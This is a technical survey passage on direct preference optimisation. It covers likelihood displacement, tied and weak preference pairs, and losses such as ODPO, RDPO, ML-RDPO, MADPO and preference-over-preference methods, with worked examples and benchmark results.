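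With very little data, DPO may improve a model only slightly before overfitting begins. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets and scored its text by overlap with reference sonnets. DPO added 0.19 points with 97 pairs, 0.28 with 65 pairs on new prompts, and nothing with 325 pairs made from just 65 prompts. The 325 pairs repeated the same prompts with slightly different rejected continuations, so they contained little new information. The differences are tiny, though, and the task is far from ordinary chat.

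### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Moderate likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's probability during training, can accompany better answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after their probability had dropped a lot. They note that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so almost any change from that model makes those responses less likely.

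The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Unintentional Unalignment* by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

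The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, h, and each token z has its own vector, W_z. A higher dot product of the two makes the token more likely. If we treat the token vectors as fixed, training on "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never, and every other token's score rises or falls depending on how well its vector aligns with that direction.

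Suppose each token vector has two coordinates, one for negativity and one for how well the word serves as a plain answer. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" be (2, 0) and "Yes" be (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (−1, 1), which raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", moving h by 1.5 times this direction gives "Yes" about 70% and "No" about 30%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown twentyfold, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

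Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They took unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train, and used a judge model to mark refusals. They labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. They then trained with DPO solely to make the model refuse, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The falls on test prompts were similar.

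In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The preference between two refusals was weak for this training, but DPO gave these pairs the same initial weight as pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. The results were similar when the researchers picked the preferred answer at random in pairs where both answers were of the same kind, so the harm didn't depend on the reward model's judgement about which refusal was better.

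Their theory attributes the harm to similarity between responses, not to weak preference. They measure similarity with a score called CHES. If S_w is the sum of the vectors h that the model computes along the chosen response, and S_l is the corresponding sum for the rejected one, the score is

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

A higher score predicts a greater fall in the chosen response's probability. In a test of this prediction, UltraFeedback pairs were sorted by score and three models were trained on separate groups of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores.

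The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Similarity in the network's internal representation matters more. This qualifies the result from the word-counting model that Fisch and colleagues analysed, in which sharing most words was enough to cause problems. CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, because its sum then has more terms.

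Training on the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. In this dataset, low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so weak preference and similarity mostly coincided, but they need not in other datasets. For example, the safe and dangerous answers in pair A could have very similar representations even though the preference between them is strong.

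IPO's finite target for the margin doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues obtained similar results with IPO in the single-token tests and on UltraFeedback.

### How many pairs are nearly tied

Weak pairs are common in the most widely used datasets. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave the two responses about the same score in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the version of UltraFeedback used to train Zephyr. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally, and both answers correctly say that she was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each a score of 8.5, but the dataset marks one as chosen and the other as rejected.

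Wrong labels are also common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Some of these pairs will reflect the reward model's mistakes, and others will be near-ties. The effect of weak preferences is hard to isolate because judges most often mislabel the pairs with the smallest differences.

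### Adding tied pairs to the training data

The most direct test adds near-ties to a dataset of clear preferences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did this for translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. A French-to-English set had about 800 of each.

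The summarisation data had no quality scores, so the researchers trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as a tie. This marked 15.3% of the pairs as ties.

DPO did best on all three tasks when trained on clear pairs alone. Adding the tied pairs worsened its results at nearly every distance from the reference model and kept it closer to that model. The ties also slowed the learning of clear preferences, and margins on the clear translation pairs grew much less than without the ties.

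The researchers then tried two losses that treat a tie as a separate outcome. One, DPO-RK, uses a model of choice that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that judges can't detect a difference below some threshold α. If m is the implicit margin in favour of the first response, the probabilities are

P(first preferred) = σ(m − α) and
P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α).

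With α = log 3, or about 1.1, judges declare a tie half the time when two responses are equally good. At the reward gaps in the drug-dose example, they would declare a tie in 5% of judgements of pair A and 49% of pair B. A tie label gives some of the information about preference strength that is lost in a forced choice. The loss on a pair marked as a tie is lowest at m = 0, so training on that pair moves the margin towards zero whether it is positive or negative. The other loss, DPO-D, uses a formula by Davidson and has a similar effect.

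With the same clear and tied pairs, both losses avoided the drop in performance seen with DPO. They performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the resulting models stayed closer to the reference model.

They did produce more sensible margins. The table gives the mean implicit margin and its standard deviation on unseen Chinese-to-English pairs at β = 0.1.

| Loss and training data | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
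|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When DPO trained a model only on clear pairs, the model's margins on tied pairs averaged near zero but varied widely. For most tied pairs, it gave one response a choice probability close to 1. Removing weak pairs from training therefore protected translation quality but did not teach the model to recognise a weak preference.

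### Mixed results for chat models

Guo and colleagues tested ties in chat using a loss called TODO, which is based on the same kind of model as DPO-RK and has a threshold of 0.5. They counted two responses with the same score as a tie, and built four training sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% ties. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on each set for three epochs. The averages below are over six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

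| Measure | Loss | No ties | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Mistral | DPO | 6.46 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| | TODO | 6.74 | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.24 |
| Six-test average, Mistral | DPO | 66.2 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| | TODO | 71.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 67.4 |
| Six-test average, Llama | DPO | 70.8 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| | TODO | 71.0 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

DPO's MT-Bench score with Mistral fell steadily as the share of ties grew. With Llama 3, it stayed between 6.5 and 6.8, with no trend. On the six tests, Mistral scored more than four points higher with 10% or 20% ties than with none, then fell back at 30%. Ties alone can't easily explain such large swings in both directions.

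TODO usually beat DPO, but the results don't suggest that its handling of ties was the main reason. With Mistral, its lead on MT-Bench was 0.28 points when the data had no ties and 0.10 when ties made up 30% of the data. The lead should have grown if handling ties were TODO's main advantage. TODO's own score fell by half a point as the share of ties rose. Much of its lead probably comes from requiring a larger margin on clear pairs than DPO does.

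In a separate comparison with Mistral, the effect of ties on DPO also depended on the source of the labels. Adding 20% ties to UltraFeedback lowered DPO's MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 5.55. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people cast the votes, training on a set with 17% ties raised the score from 5.50 to 5.71. TODO's score rose with ties on both datasets, from 5.85 to 5.96 on UltraFeedback and from 5.52 to 5.83 on Chatbot Arena. The evidence that ties harm DPO is therefore stronger for translation and summarisation than for chat.

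Nath and colleagues found that near-ties can even be useful if the loss doesn't require the model to favour one response over the other. Their method, DPL, combines three loss terms. The first trains the model to imitate the chosen response, the second raises that response's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, and the third makes the rejected one less likely. GPT-4's scores for the responses set the weight of each term. When the two scores are nearly equal, the second term has a weight of zero. If both are at least 7 out of 10, the model only learns to imitate the chosen response, and if both are below 4, it only learns to avoid the rejected one.

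The DPL experiments used Phi-3 Mini, a small model, trained on UltraFeedback and on Reddit summaries. Leaving out the near-ties lowered DPL's win rate against four other methods, as judged by a reward model, by an average of 1.5 points for one version and 3.7 points for another. When GPT-4o chose the best of six models' answers to UltraFeedback prompts, the better version of DPL won 21.3% of the time, KTO 17.1% and SimPO 13.2%.

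This experiment supports using near-ties as examples of good or bad answers. It can't show whether near-ties harm DPO, because the researchers did not train a model with it. Leaving out the near-ties also reduced the amount of training data, which could by itself explain a small fall.

### Separating strength from other causes

The studies of Zephyr, ranking accuracy and over-optimisation don't vary preference strength, so they can't show whether ignoring it causes harm. The table lists the experiments that vary the share of weak pairs and shows how well each one separates the effect of weak preferences from three other possible causes.

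| Experiment | Label noise | Amount of training | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in translation | yes | only when comparing losses | partly |
| Ties in summarisation | no | only when comparing losses | no |
| TODO | no | yes | no |
| DPL without near-ties | no | no | no |
| Pairs of refusals | partly | no | partly |

The translation experiment controls best for label noise. The chosen translation in a tied pair always had the higher BLEURT score, and BLEURT was also the test metric, so no label was wrong by that standard. BLOOMZ-mt generated the translations itself, so they matched the policy at the start of training, although not later. However, adding the ties doubled the number of pairs. The comparison between DPO and the tie-aware losses avoids this problem by using the same training data for each loss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how ties are handled, because the tie-aware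 losses also treat clear pairs differently.

TODO's experiment keeps the number of pairs and epochs fixed, so longer training can't explain its results. But each added tie replaces a clear pair, so a set with 30% ties has 14,000 clear pairs instead of 20,000. DPO also receives an arbitrary label when two responses have the same score. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the harm of ignoring strength from the harm of random labels or fewer clear pairs.

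Stale data is an unlikely cause in the refusal experiment, because the model had written the harmful training pairs itself, while pairs of answers from a range of other models caused no displacement. The main alternative explanation is similarity between the two answers in a pair. This could also affect the translation results, since two translations with almost the same score may be similar in other ways.

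Weak pairs don't seem to be the only source of overfitting. *DA-DPO* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, found that training over-optimised on the pairs whose responses were easiest to tell apart. A variant that accounts for difficulty slowed the growth of rewards on those pairs and reduced overfitting. If easy pairs are mostly those with obvious differences, removing the weak pairs wouldn't solve this problem.

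The quality of the chosen response may matter more than the gap in quality between it and the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) built separate UltraFeedback training sets with large or small gaps and with good or poor chosen responses. Among the small-gap sets, better chosen responses raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.3% to 28.4%. Across the experiments, the quality of the chosen response had a much larger effect than the size of the gap. If a study compares weak and strong pairs without matching the quality of their chosen responses, differences in its results could therefore come from that quality rather than from preference strength.

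Comparing some pairs of responses more often than others can also do harm, even when no labels are weak or wrong. In the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, uneven comparison counts led DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive to rank the best response last. DPO and IPO avoided this failure when the counts were equal.

The tie experiments all compare near-ties with clear preferences, so they don't test clear preferences that differ in importance, such as correcting a dangerous dose and correcting an obvious spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum's artificial experiment comes closer, because its error-free labels and identical training pairs rule out label noise and extra training as explanations for cardinal DPO's advantage. But cardinal DPO also replaced the logistic loss with a squared error. Measuring how much of the advantage came from preference strength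 alone would have required a third model, trained with a squared error and one fixed target.

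## Losses that take preference strength as an input

A developer who has an estimate of how much better each chosen response is can use it in the loss to raise the margin that the chosen response needs, turn a one-sided label into a probability, set a target for the margin, or change how strongly a pair affects training. In the drug-dose example, some of these methods give pair A (the dangerous dose) a best margin of 4 and pair B (the clumsy wording) a best margin of 0.4, the true gaps. Others leave both best margins infinite, as DPO does, and one gives the wording pair more influence on training than the dose pair.

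Below, g is the estimated gap and m is the policy's implicit margin. The worked examples assume g is correct, except those about bad ratings.

### Offsets inside the sigmoid

Amini and colleagues subtract an offset from the implicit margin. Their method, ODPO (DPO with an offset), has the loss

−log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α · f(g).

Here f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset, so α = 0 gives DPO. The paper justifies the formula using the Bradley-Terry model's random noise. If this noise is added to each implicit reward, σ(m) is the probability that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, and σ(m − Δ) is the probability that it scores higher by more than Δ.

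If the offset is the full gap, a pair's weight at the start of training is σ(g), which is 0.982 for pair A and 0.599 for pair B, while DPO gives both pairs 0.5. The difference widens as the margins grow. At a margin of 2, the weights are 0.881 and 0.168, compared with 0.119 for both pairs under DPO.

With one label per pair, an offset keeps pair A's margin ahead of pair B's but doesn't limit either, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When each pair is trained alone by plain gradient descent, a run just long enough to bring the margin to 2.2 under DPO brings it to 5.5 for pair A and 2.5 for pair B with the offset. If training continues, both margins keep rising, and the difference between them settles at 3.6, the difference between the two gaps.

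In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the gap instead of the gap itself. This gives offsets of 1.39 for pair A and −0.92 for pair B, and starting weights of 0.80 and 0.29. Any gap below 1 produces a negative offset, which makes the push weaker than DPO's. This probably affected their experiment on toxic text, where a classifier scored the responses. If the scores were probabilities, no gap could exceed 1, so ODPO could only have weakened the push, most of all on nearly tied pairs.

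ODPO nevertheless did well in that experiment. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, while ODPO cut it almost in half. The methods were closer with 10,000 pairs. On positive film reviews, the researchers trained GPT-2-large at many values of β and identified the runs that no other run beat on both sentiment and distance from the reference model. All of the unbeaten runs used ODPO when the dataset had 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did when it had 7,500. The logarithm of the gap also worked better than the full gap on this task, reaching a sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 rather than about 1.

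The only test with human scores used Reddit summaries, which people had rated on a seven-point scale. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with ODPO beat one trained with DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so only the 62% result is clearly better than chance.

### Soft labels

DPO treats a single label as if the chosen response would win every comparison. A soft label replaces that certainty with a probability p, which a developer can calculate from the gap as σ(g). The loss becomes

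−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

which is the average DPO loss over many votes of which a share p favour the chosen response. The loss is lowest at m = g, so one accurate rating does the work of many votes. Pair A has a best margin of 4 and pair B a best margin of 0.4. At the start of training, the push on each margin is p − 0.5, which is 0.48 for pair A and 0.10 for pair B.

Soft labels barely distinguish between the largest gaps because probabilities flatten out near 1. Suppose another pair has an even more dangerous answer and a gap of 8. Its soft label is 0.9997, compared with 0.982 for pair A. Once its margin reaches 4, the remaining push is only 0.018, so training may end long before the margin reaches 8.

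NVIDIA used a loss of this kind, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), for its 2024 model Nemotron-4 340B. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, describe RPO as a KL divergence between two choice probabilities, one implied by the policy's margin and the other by the rating gap. The divergence is zero only when the margin equals the gap. They found RPO difficult to tune, although in one of their six benchmark comparisons it beat every other method they tried.

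### Regression on the gap

A squared error, (g − m)², is also smallest when the margin equals the gap, and it doesn't flatten out. The starting push is 2g, or 8 for pair A and 0.8 for pair B. For the answer with a gap of 8, the push at a margin of 4 is still 8. Cardinal DPO uses this loss and bases the gap on the amounts people said they would pay. Fisch and colleagues use the difference between a reward model's scores and call the method distilled DPO.

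Distilled DPO also works on pairs that no judge has labelled, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of both g and m and leaves the loss the same. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and it can score all the pairs before training starts. Fisch and colleagues prove that, given the true rewards and data covering every possible pair of responses, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the RLHF objective. The proof doesn't require judges to follow the Bradley-Terry model. REBEL, another method from 2024, applies the same loss online, to responses sampled during training.

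Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on data with a misleading pattern. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and treated it as ground truth, using it to relabel the data and grade the results. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Longer summaries tended to win in the relabelled data as a whole, so the sets in which shorter summaries usually won were misleading about how length related to reward.

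For each set, they trained a new reward model on the biased labels and distilled it into a small PaLM 2 language model. Distillation beat DPO and IPO when the longer summary was preferred in at most 50% of comparisons or in more than 60%. A version with five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, did best on the sets that favoured short summaries. It matched the policy to whichever reward model was closest to the policy, and added a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The closest reward model often had the opposite bias to the training set, which probably explains the improvement.

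### Changing the weight of a pair

The simplest way to use a gap is to multiply the DPO loss by it, which gives −g log σ(m). The starting push is then 2 for pair A and 0.2 for pair B, but with one-sided labels the margin that minimises the loss is still infinite for both. MAPPO (2025), which Viano and colleagues used as a baseline, multiplies β by the gap for the rejected response only. In pair A, it would push the dangerous dose down four times as hard as it pushes the safe one up. In pair B, it would push the clumsy wording down only 0.4 times as hard as it pushes the better wording up.

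β-DPO (2024) adjusts β for each batch of training pairs. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, gives its formula as

β_batch = β · [1 + s · (h̄ − h₀)],

where h̄ is the batch's average implicit margin before multiplication by β, h₀ is a threshold, and s is a setting between 0 and 1. Batches that the policy already separates well get a larger β, which is meant to prevent overfitting. β-DPO also favours pairs whose margins are near the threshold when it samples each batch. It takes all this information from the policy's own margins, so it measures how far training has gone on a pair, not how much better the chosen response is.

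Rho points out two other weaknesses. If pairs A and B fall in the same batch, they get the same β. The formula can also produce a negative β, for example when s is 0.5 and the average margin is more than 2 below the threshold. The loss would then reward the model for making rejected responses more likely.

Rho's own method, MADPO, sets a weight for each pair from a reward model's estimate of the gap. It starts with a coefficient c that is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones, and equals 1 at a threshold τ. If h is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, the weight on the DPO loss is

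σ(c · h) / σ(h) when h is above −τ, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 2, and c is 4 for pair B and 0.5 for pair A. The weights are then 1.39 for pair B and 0.90 for pair A, so their starting pushes are 0.69 and 0.45. With a single label, the best margin is still infinite for both pairs. With many labels from Bradley-Terry judges, the best margin for pair B is c times the gap, or 1.6. MADPO therefore trains the policy to separate pair B's two wordings as if the difference between them were four times its actual size.

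MADPO's amplification comes from raising the weight of labels that agree with the reward model and lowering the weight of those that contradict it. For example, if a judge marks the clumsy wording in pair B as better, h is −0.4 and the weight falls to 0.42. MADPO may therefore help partly by reducing the influence of wrong labels.

The damping of strong pairs is weaker than Rho's theory suggests. His first proposition gives a best margin of c times the gap for every pair, which would be 2 for pair A. But reversed labels on strong pairs give very negative values of h, which get a weight of 1, so the best margin for pair A is actually log(σ(2)/σ(−4)), or 3.9. However small c is, damping can't lower the best margin by more than log 2, or about 0.7.

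Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with each method, and an AI judge compared the results on 1,000 prompts. MADPO's net win rate (the share of wins minus the share of losses) was 31 to 35 points against DPO, 65 to 68 against IPO and 2 to 11 against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. The comparison may be unfair to IPO, because Rho tried no β above 0.1, while Viano and colleagues got good results from IPO with a β of 0.8 and an adjustment for length.

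Almost all of the improvement came from amplifying weak pairs. Against the model before preference training, DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45 points, while damping alone reached 48 to 52 and amplification alone reached 80 to 83. Adding damping to amplification added 5 points when the model always chose its most likely next token, but made no clear difference at higher temperatures.

### Three losses that combine labels with ratings

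Because many datasets contain both a label and a rating gap, and either may be wrong, Viano and colleagues propose three losses, each with a setting for how much to trust the ratings.

Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeats the derivation of DPO. The resulting loss is

−log σ(m − (β/β₁) · g),

where a smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. This is an offset like ODPO's, but g is now signed, so it is negative when the rejected response has the higher rating. If a judge reverses the label on pair A but the ratings are right, g is −4 and the starting weight is only 0.018. RDPO therefore almost ignores a label that accurate ratings strongly contradict.

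In their main experiments, Viano and colleagues set both β and β₁ to 0.1, so the offset is the rating gap itself. If the ratings are accurate and each pair has many Bradley-Terry labels, RDPO counts preference strength twice, once from the split in the labels and once from the ratings. The best margins become 8 for pair A and 0.8 for pair B, the same margins that RLHF would produce with a β of 0.05.

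Rating IPO (RIPO) uses a squared error instead:

(m − (β/β₁) · g − 1/2)².

With β₁ equal to β, the best margins are finite, at 4.5 and 0.9, but adding IPO's constant target of 1/2 more than doubles the true gap in pair B. With RIPO, the policy can also learn the right preference from a wrong label. If a judge prefers the dangerous dose, g is −4 and the best margin in favour of that dose is −3.5, so the policy still learns to prefer the safe one.

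ML-RDPO, which stands for maximum-likelihood RDPO, treats the label and the rating as separate pieces of evidence about the same reward. It assumes that the rating gap equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V. The loss adds the two kinds of evidence together:

−log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V).

The first term is DPO's loss and the second is a weighted version of distilled DPO's. At V = 1, the best margins are 4.02 for pair A and 0.73 for pair B, because the label pushes both margins slightly above the ratings. As V grows, the loss approaches DPO's. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO also works when only some pairs have ratings, while RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair.

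ML-RDPO also assumes that, for a given pair, errors in the rating are independent of errors in the label. This doesn't hold for UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the paper's experiments, where the label only records which response GPT-4 scored higher. If GPT-4 misjudges a response badly enough to reverse the order, the label and the rating are both wrong.

### Avoiding an exponential cost

Viano and colleagues prove that ratings can greatly reduce the number of pairs a method needs. Let R be the largest possible reward, N the number of pairs, |Π| the number of policies the network can represent, and C a measure of how poorly the data covers those policies' responses. They compare how far each trained policy may fall short of the best one under a KL-penalised objective. Ignoring constants, the known bound for DPO is

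√(C · E_DPO), where E_DPO = R² · e^(4R) · log|Π| / N.

The corresponding bound for RDPO is

√(C · min(E_DPO, E_rating)),

where E_rating is the average squared difference between the rating gaps and the true gaps. For ML-RDPO, the bound is

√(C · min(e^R · R², R² + V) · log|Π| / N).

The exponential factor arises because binary labels carry little information about the size of large differences, whereas a rating measures the gap directly. With V = 1, replacing e^R · R² with R² + V reduces the number of pairs needed for a given bound by a factor of about 50 when R is 4, and by more than 20,000 when R is 10. These figures compare upper bounds, so the actual reduction could be much smaller. Other researchers have conjectured that an offline method with only binary labels can't avoid the exponential factor.

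ML-RDPO averages out independent rating errors, so the bound in its guarantee keeps shrinking as the dataset grows. RDPO's bound levels off at a point set by the accuracy of the ratings, and improves again only when there is enough data for the labels alone to give a tighter bound. RDPO's theorem allows for any kind of rating error, while ML-RDPO's requires the ratings to be right on average. If AI judges avoid the ends of a scale, they consistently underestimate the largest gaps, and more data won't correct that.

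The proofs also restrict the policy. For RDPO, the margin minus the offset must stay between −R and R, which rules out the infinite margins that ordinary training allows. Viano and colleagues added a penalty that encourages this bound, and it improved results with two of their models.

### When the ratings are wrong

The guarantee that RDPO does at least as well as DPO depends on setting β₁ according to the accuracy of the ratings, which a developer rarely knows. To test what happens when the setting is wrong, Viano and colleagues swapped the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of UltraFeedback pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The swaps made almost no difference with β₁ at 1/10, but with β₁ at 1/40 performance fell quickly as the share of swapped scores rose. Adding random noise to the scores had a similar effect.

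The setting of β₁ affects how much the policy can learn from a pair whose scores are swapped. Suppose the true gap is 2, so that swapping the scores makes g −2. With β₁ at 1/10, the pair's starting weight is 0.119, and the policy can still learn slowly from the label. With β₁ at 1/40, the offset is four times as large and the starting weight is 0.0003, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

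Swapped ratings could do more harm under regression than with an offset, which can cancel the effect of a correct label but not reverse it. In the same experiments, ML-RDPO used a V of 1/100, at which the best margin is almost exactly the rating gap. Swapping the ratings in pair A would make the best margin about −4, and the policy would learn to recommend the dangerous dose even though the label is correct.

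### Benchmark results for the combined losses

Viano and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the others. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO led with Mistral and Zephyr, and RPO led with Llama. The methods that used only labels (DPO, IPO and SimPO) or only ratings (distilled DPO) did worse. When the researchers compared each trained model with its own starting point instead of GPT-4, RDPO had the highest average win rate and varied least between models.

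In a test with Mistral, ML-RDPO also beat DPO when only half of the training pairs had ratings. RDPO's advantage was larger in smaller models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), where its win rates exceeded 90%.

Differences in training settings may explain some of these results. Most methods used a β of 0.1, but RDPO's offset is meant to produce the policy that a β of 0.05 would give, so a comparison with DPO at 0.05 would have been fairer. ML-RDPO's lead over distilled DPO is also hard to attribute to the labels. With V at 1/100, the rating term's starting push on pair A is 400 and the label term's is 0.5, so ML-RDPO has nearly the same target as distilled DPO. However, distilled DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of the study's standard 10⁻⁶.

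### Asking which preference is stronger

People may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger than to put a number on either. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, build a loss on such judgements. An annotator sees two preference pairs, which can come from different prompts, and picks the one with the larger difference between its responses. If m_s is the policy's implicit margin on the stronger pair and m_w its margin on the weaker one, the loss is

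−log σ(m_s − m_w).

The weaker pair's margin, m_w, acts as an offset for the stronger pair. Training treats m_w as a fixed number because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. To keep training stable, the method limits the offset to between 0 and 10 and calculates it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

Suppose an annotator judges the preference in pair A to be stronger than the one in pair B. At the start, both margins are 0 and pair A has a weight of 0.5, as in DPO. If both margins later reach 2, pair A still has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.119 under DPO. The offset is pair B's margin, so it is already in the same units as pair A's margin and nobody has to decide how many units a rating point is worth.

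Comparing pairs from different prompts also shows something binary labels can't, which is that the dose matters more than the wording. But it only ranks preferences by strength, so an annotator's answer doesn't show whether avoiding one dangerous dose is worth more than improving the wording of ten answers.

Chittepu and colleagues first derived these comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They tried equal sampling, which used every pair twice as the stronger pair in a comparison, and random sampling, which drew pairs at random. Under random sampling, the strongest pairs appeared as the stronger pair about four times each and the weakest hardly at all. In the table, accuracy is the share of unseen pairs that the model ranked correctly by implicit reward, and correlation is between its margins and the score gaps. The win rates against DPO are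 based on judgements by UltraRM, a reward model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for response length.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed offset of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score gap as offset | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score gap as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
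| Compared preferences, equal sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The same score gaps worked much better as offsets than as weights. NVIDIA found the opposite for reward models trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, where the scaled loss beat the margin loss. The best way to use preference strength may therefore depend on whether the model ranks responses or writes them.

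Random sampling had a win rate 1.1 points higher than using the scores themselves as offsets, even though the comparisons contain less information. This difference is within the margin of error. The comparison dataset also had 120,000 examples, twice as many as the original dataset, so extra training may have contributed.

In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000 pairs. The resulting model beat DPO 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a model that used the score gaps as offsets. On RewardBench, which tests ranking rather than writing, the first model scored 73.5% and DPO scored 73.9%.

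### Whether correct ranking needs a margin

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use statistical learning theory to argue for offsets. They prove that coming close to the lowest possible DPO loss does not guarantee that a model ranks responses correctly for every dataset if the available models can all give some pairs of responses nearly equal scores. They expect neural networks to do this with near-synonyms.

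Suppose that no available model can separate two nearly synonymous responses by a margin of more than 0.001. A model that scores them equally has a loss of 0.6931, which is 0.0005 above the best available model's loss of 0.6926. The model that scores them equally hasn't learned which response is better, but its loss is almost as low.

This is a worst case, but Mohri and Zhong also prove that DPO leads to correct rankings on a finite dataset with consistent labels if the model can separate every pair, because training can then widen the margins without limit. They count this as success because they care only about the order. Azar and colleagues describe this growth as overfitting, since a correct ranking doesn't require an infinite margin.

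As a remedy, Mohri and Zhong subtract a margin γ inside the loss. They prove that a model's ranking error, beyond the lowest the available models could achieve, is at most its excess loss divided by log(1 + e^γ), plus a term for how far the available models fall short of the margin. Raising γ from 0 to 4 cuts the multiplier on the excess loss from 1.44 to 0.25 but can increase the shortfall term. The margin improves the guarantee only on pairs that the model can separate. For the near-synonyms, the shortfall term is close to 1, so the bound allows the model to be wrong every time.

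The shortfall also depends on the shape of the loss. If γ is 4 but the model can't produce a margin above 2, the bound on the error rate can't fall below 53% with DPO's logistic loss. With a cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³, where u is the margin minus γ, the bound can fall to 22%. A steeper loss therefore gives a better guarantee, but it also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, including mislabelled pairs.

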